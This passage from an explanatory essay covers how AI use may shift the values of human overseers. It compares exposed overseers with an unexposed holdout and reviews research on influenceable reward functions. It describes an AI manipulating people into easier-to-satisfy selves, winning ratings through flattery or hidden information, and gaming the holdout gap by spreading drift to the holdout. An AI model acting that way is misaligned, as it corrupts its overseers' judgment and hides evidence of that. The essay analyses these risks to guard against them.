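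| Gap | A word has changed its meaning | The panels disagree about whether an act is "honest" but agree about whether it is acceptable |
| Gap | The holdout has changed | It moved most on questions about technology, or among members who know one another |
| Gap | Different kinds of people dropped out | The gap shrinks when the developer tests the people who left and counts them in their original panels |
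| No gap | No drift | The margin of error is narrow and little AI influence reached the holdout |
| No gap | Both panels drifted together | Both have moved away from answers that people gave before 2022 |
| No gap | Too few people | The margin of error is wide enough to include a large drift |

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI changes what terms such as "honesty" mean in practice, so the two groups may differ over words rather than values. Now that millions of people write with AI, it matters ethically whether a person or a program wrote a letter. Exposed overseers might call an AI-drafted letter of condolence honest and holdout members might not, even if both groups object equally to lying. Each test case should therefore describe what somebody did, and both groups should judge whether it was acceptable.

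Several explanations can be true at once. In the two-panel example, 0.3 points of the exposed panel's rise were left to attribute to AI. Suppose this gap falls to 0.22 points when the developer counts the people who left, and to 0.12 when both panels have the same facts. At most 0.12 points would then reflect a change in values. With 236 people per panel and one dilemma, the margin of error would be about 0.35 points either way, so the developer couldn't distinguish even the original 0.3 from chance.

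### When AI can change the person who judges it

Even if a large study ruled out the other explanations and showed that the overseers' values had changed, it would still be hard to say whether the change was bad. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Most alignment methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that gives a score to each thing the AI might do. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the rule depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change that state as well as the outside world. The same action can therefore get different scores from the same person at different times.

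In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob scores each action as follows:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Over three steps, natural Bob would give a total of 30 to a system that always does nothing and −300 to one that always shows him conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob would give −300 to the first and +300 to the second. A third method is to add up the scores Bob actually gives at each step, whatever state he is in. Doing nothing still totals 30, but showing him conspiracy theories totals 100 (−100 + 100 + 100). A system that maximises this total will convert Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection.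 With only two steps, it would do nothing, because that would total 20 and conspiracy theories would total 0.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy (a rule for choosing the AI's actions) is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because natural Bob and influenced Bob want opposite policies.

The scores don't justify siding with natural Bob, as most people would. Carroll and colleagues give the same scores to Diana, who is lying tired on the couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised, she does, even for times when she is tired. Many people would approve of the nudge, although some would say the trainer should respect her initial preference. The two examples are mathematically identical, so the mathematics can't show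 which influence is acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences a person's reward function if that function develops differently from how it would have without the AI. The holdout panel approximates how the exposed panel would have developed without the AI, so a real gap between randomly assigned panels is evidence of influence. This definition of influence covers accidental side effects as well as deliberate manipulation, and includes both good and bad changes.

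One possible compromise between the two versions is a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, described by Carroll and colleagues, to take a weighted average of what a person's different selves want. For Bob, doing nothing at every step comes out best only if his natural self gets more than about 65% of the weight. But we can't find the right weight by surveying either self.

### Eight notions of alignment

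Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgment an AI should satisfy when people change. Each one either permits harmful influence in at least one example or prevents the AI from doing much.

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI can turn people into someone easier to satisfy, as it does with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so the AI has even more reason to influence people |
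| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that path, and may still harm them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | The AI can often do almost nothing |
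| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | The AI may offer clickbait that pleases people now and costs their trust later |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | The AI may act only if no version would prefer inaction, which often rules out everything |

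The last notion can work when people's possible selves agree on enough. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. With Bob and Diana, it may do nothing.

Final reward is the most relevant to overseers because it resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. People rate an answer after reading it, so their rating can reflect how the answer influenced them as well as how good it was. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system trained this way may learn to win approval through flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. The developer should therefore be more suspicious if overseers have become more accepting of whatever the AI already does than if they have become harder to please. Greater acceptance doesn't prove corruption,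 since the AI's work may also be better than they first thought.

These deliberately simple examples prove that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows every reward function a person could have and what would cause each one. Real developers don't know this, so their problem is harder.

### Judging by how people would have changed without AI

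Natural shifts reward needs the information that a holdout is meant to provide. It scores each action by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the AI:

score at each step = sum over possible states of (probability of that state without AI × score in that state)

Suppose that after five years, 70% of the holdout put honesty first and 30% put family harmony first. People who put honesty first give −10 to an AI that hides the father's diagnosis, and people who put harmony first give it +10. The holdout's average score is therefore 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10, or −4. If 60% of the exposed panel now put harmony first and 40% put honesty first, their average is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 10, or +2. An AI guided by the exposed panel would hide the diagnosis, and one guided by the holdout would not.

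The holdout can estimate these shares for the whole group, but it can't show which overseers would have put honesty first without AI.

Training the AI to satisfy the holdout's preferences could also go wrong, and Carroll and colleagues give two examples. In the first, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. Without AI, he never tries and keeps his ambition. An AI that follows the preferences he would have had without it will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him. He then hates his life, but his unhappiness doesn't affect the AI's score, because the score depends only on what he would have wanted if he had never tried.

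The second example is clickbait. A reader who has seen little of it still trusts headlines and would rate the next sensational one highly. A system that follows this reader's preferences keeps serving clickbait to the actual reader, who has become disillusioned.

In both examples, the unexposed person lacks experience that the exposed person has. Holdout members might likewise approve of an AI that writes every condolence letter for a hospital, because they have never read a hundred letters that all sound the same. Overseers who have read them might object, and the two groups would then diverge because the overseers understand the problem better.

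A developer even has to choose what "without AI" means, such as whether holdout members work alone or with human assistants. Carroll and colleagues make a similar choice in the clickbait example, where they treat ordinary news as the default but admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Is the unexposed view a safe default?

To avoid AI manipulation, a person could cut off all outside contact, even with other people, since they might be passing on what an AI wanted them to say. Wei Dai considered this defence but thought it would badly harm the person's moral development. People improve their values partly by hearing objections and meeting others who live differently.

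This creates a dilemma in designing a holdout. Members who live at home and talk to whomever they like can keep developing morally, but AI still influences them through other people. A residential programme protects its members better from that influence but exposes them to fewer new arguments. If a strictly isolated group ended up disagreeing with the overseers, the group's own stagnation could well be the cause.

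The opposing view is that an uninfluenced starting point is still the safest default. Nobody has optimised the holdout's values to suit an AI system. An unexposed person can also hear the overseers' arguments later and change her mind, but an overseer can't undo years of exposure. ParetoUD similarly uses the absence of AI as its default, allowing influence only if every version of the person finds the result at least as good as having no AI. Carroll and colleagues accept that this risks favouring inaction.

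Both views are reasonable if the default is temporary. While nobody knows why the panels differ, a developer has good reason not to make the AI more dependent on the overseers' new values. That doesn't make the holdout's values correct, and the longer the developer relies on them without investigating, the more Dai's objection matters.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Some philosophers judge a change in values by how it happened rather than by the resulting values. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* and a related online essay, Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues that values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI should neither cause illegitimate change nor prevent legitimate change. On this view, a developer can fail even if its overseers never drift, because the AI may have stopped them from learning.

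Ammann's essay compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he listens closely for weeks and goes to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps offering and becomes obsessed. Daniel's change seems legitimate, Elsa's doesn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between, although they all end up with the same taste. For Ammann, the main difference is how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

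Most overseers would resemble Finley. They chose the work but didn't set out to change their values, and they can't easily stop reading AI output while they keep the job. A developer could make any change in their values more legitimate by letting overseers turn off the assistant, showing them opposing arguments and telling them when their ratings have shifted.

Control over the process isn't enough. One reader of Ammann's essay imagined a pill that gives you a million dollars and makes you 1% more like a murderer. Each pill makes the next more tempting, so you could freely choose each one and still become someone you would never have agreed to become. People can also misjudge how much control they have. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI could increasingly cause people's actions while they still feel in charge.

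Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer a more practical distinction. They ask whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. For example, an AI might persuade someone that a forest due for clearing is only scrubland, or it might pressure someone who knows what the forest is into putting economic needs first. A developer could correct the factual error with a map, but would have to examine the conversation to recognise the pressure.

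Researchers used an automated tool to look for risks to users, such as forming false beliefs, in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. False beliefs were the most common severe risk, appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got higher ratings than average. An exposed overseer's approval of how her own values have changed is therefore weak evidence that the change was sound. Later regret may be more informative. Some users sent messages the AI had drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me". A developer could ask former overseers, after a long break from AI, which of their old judgments they would now take back.

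*Human-AI Complementarity*, a paper from Google DeepMind, argues in its discussion that something is a human value only if people actually hold it, though people can misjudge their own values, for instance under time pressure. This view makes it harder to call any settled change corruption. If overseers still hold their new values after calm reflection, those are human values too, as are the holdout's, and the view provides no independent standard for choosing between them.

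### Giving the holdout the overseers' reasons

A developer could test whether the overseers' new values make sense to people who haven't worked with AI. Suppose overseers have come to think it more acceptable to hide the father's diagnosis. The overseers whose ratings changed write down their reasons in a supervised room without AI. Other people then restate those reasons in their own words, to remove phrases that may have come from the assistant. They also list any factual claims separately, and both groups know these facts before the test begins.

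The developer then randomly divides the holdout into three groups. One reads the overseers' reasons, one reads an equally careful case for the opposite view, and one reads neither. All three rate the dilemma and some new cases before and after the reading, and again a few weeks later.

If the overseers' reasons persuade many holdout members and arguments for the opposite view persuade few, the overseers have probably learned something they can explain. If both persuade equally well, the test shows only that holdout members are easy to persuade. If neither persuades anyone, the overseers may be unable to explain what changed their minds, or the reasons they give may not be the real cause.

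The developer should also give the holdout's reasons to some of the exposed overseers. If those overseers return to their old view after hearing them, they may have stopped thinking about considerations they still care about. This part of the test doesn't use up any holdout members.

If one group reads the overseers' reasons, a second reads the opposite case and a third reads neither, only the third can remain in the holdout. Anyone who has read the overseers' reasons has received some of AI's influence second-hand, and the opposite case could also shift its readers. If a holdout of 236 had to provide all three groups, about 79 people would be left in it, and the smallest drift the main study could reliably detect would rise from 0.20 to about 0.28 standard deviations (SD). Unless each person judged many cases, the test itself could reliably detect only differences of about 0.35 SD or more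 between two of its groups. It would be better to run the test with members who are about to leave the holdout anyway.

A persuasive argument may still be wrong. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, chatbots that argued for rival moral theories both persuaded people. A shift that lasts for weeks, like the one Teng and colleagues reported, doesn't prove that the argument was sound either. Rewriting an AI's argument by hand changes only the wording. If the AI has found a wrong argument that convinces almost everyone, as Dai feared it might, the rewritten version will convince the holdout too.

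The opposite error is also possible. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people who are coming to value something often have only a vague, partial grasp of why it is good. Before Daniel spent weeks listening to jazz, he couldn't have explained its value to himself. If overseers have learned something from thousands of cases, a two-page summary may fail to persuade anyone who hasn't seen those cases.

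### Who should act on an alarm

An investigation could take months, and the AI would meanwhile keep learning from the overseers' judgments. If 200 overseers each make 50 judgments a day, they supply 2.5 million in a year of 250 working days. When the gap exceeds the limit set in the analysis plan, the developer should stop training on judgments about the affected kind of case but keep recording them. Overseers should continue to block dangerous actions, because stopping all oversight would do more harm than a moderate drift in how they rate family dilemmas.

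None of the parties involved should decide alone what the gap means. The developer may benefit from overseers who are easier to please. The overseers would be judging their own change, and the holdout group lacks their experience. An outside body could hear from both groups and from the people their judgments affect, such as care-home residents and their families. Its members would probably use AI themselves, so they wouldn't be neutral either, but they could publish their reasons for others to challenge.

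This body could accept the change, return to the earlier guidelines or train the AI to recognise that people disagree. In the care-home case, the last option might mean the assistant asks the father how much he wants to know.

### If the gap becomes a target

A developer that wants to avoid alarms might train its AI to keep the gap between the two groups small. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes this danger, known as Goodhart's law: the more people use an indicator as a target, the less reliably it measures what they care about.

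Suppose AI has shifted the exposed panel's values by 0.30 SD and the holdout's not at all. The system could reduce the gap to 0.05 SD by influencing overseers less, so that they drift only 0.05 SD. It could also leave the panel at 0.30 SD and shift the holdout by 0.25 SD in the same direction. Both would earn the same reward, but the second would spread the drift to more people and remove most of the evidence of it.

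The system could influence the holdout without contacting its members or intending to deceive anyone. If its public version talks to millions of people, it can influence the members' friends and the articles the members read. In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, AI changed agents' goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The agents were simple, so we can infer little from the result about how fast people would change, but it is a reason not to dismiss weak influence.

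The system could also learn to influence overseers' views only on the kinds of cases that the yearly test doesn't cover. To prevent both forms of gaming, the developer should keep the gap between the groups out of the training signal and keep the test cases away from the AI. It also shouldn't select the model version with the smallest gap, because doing so repeatedly has much the same effect as training on the gap.

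Mitelut and colleagues suggest hard limits on how much AI may influence people's values. A developer could build such limits into the tools themselves, for example by having the assistant supply documents on a moral question but no verdict. This doesn't reward the system for making the two groups agree. But a limit strict enough to prevent any influence would have the same fault as constrained real-time reward, and the overseers could learn nothing from AI that the holdout hadn't learned without it.
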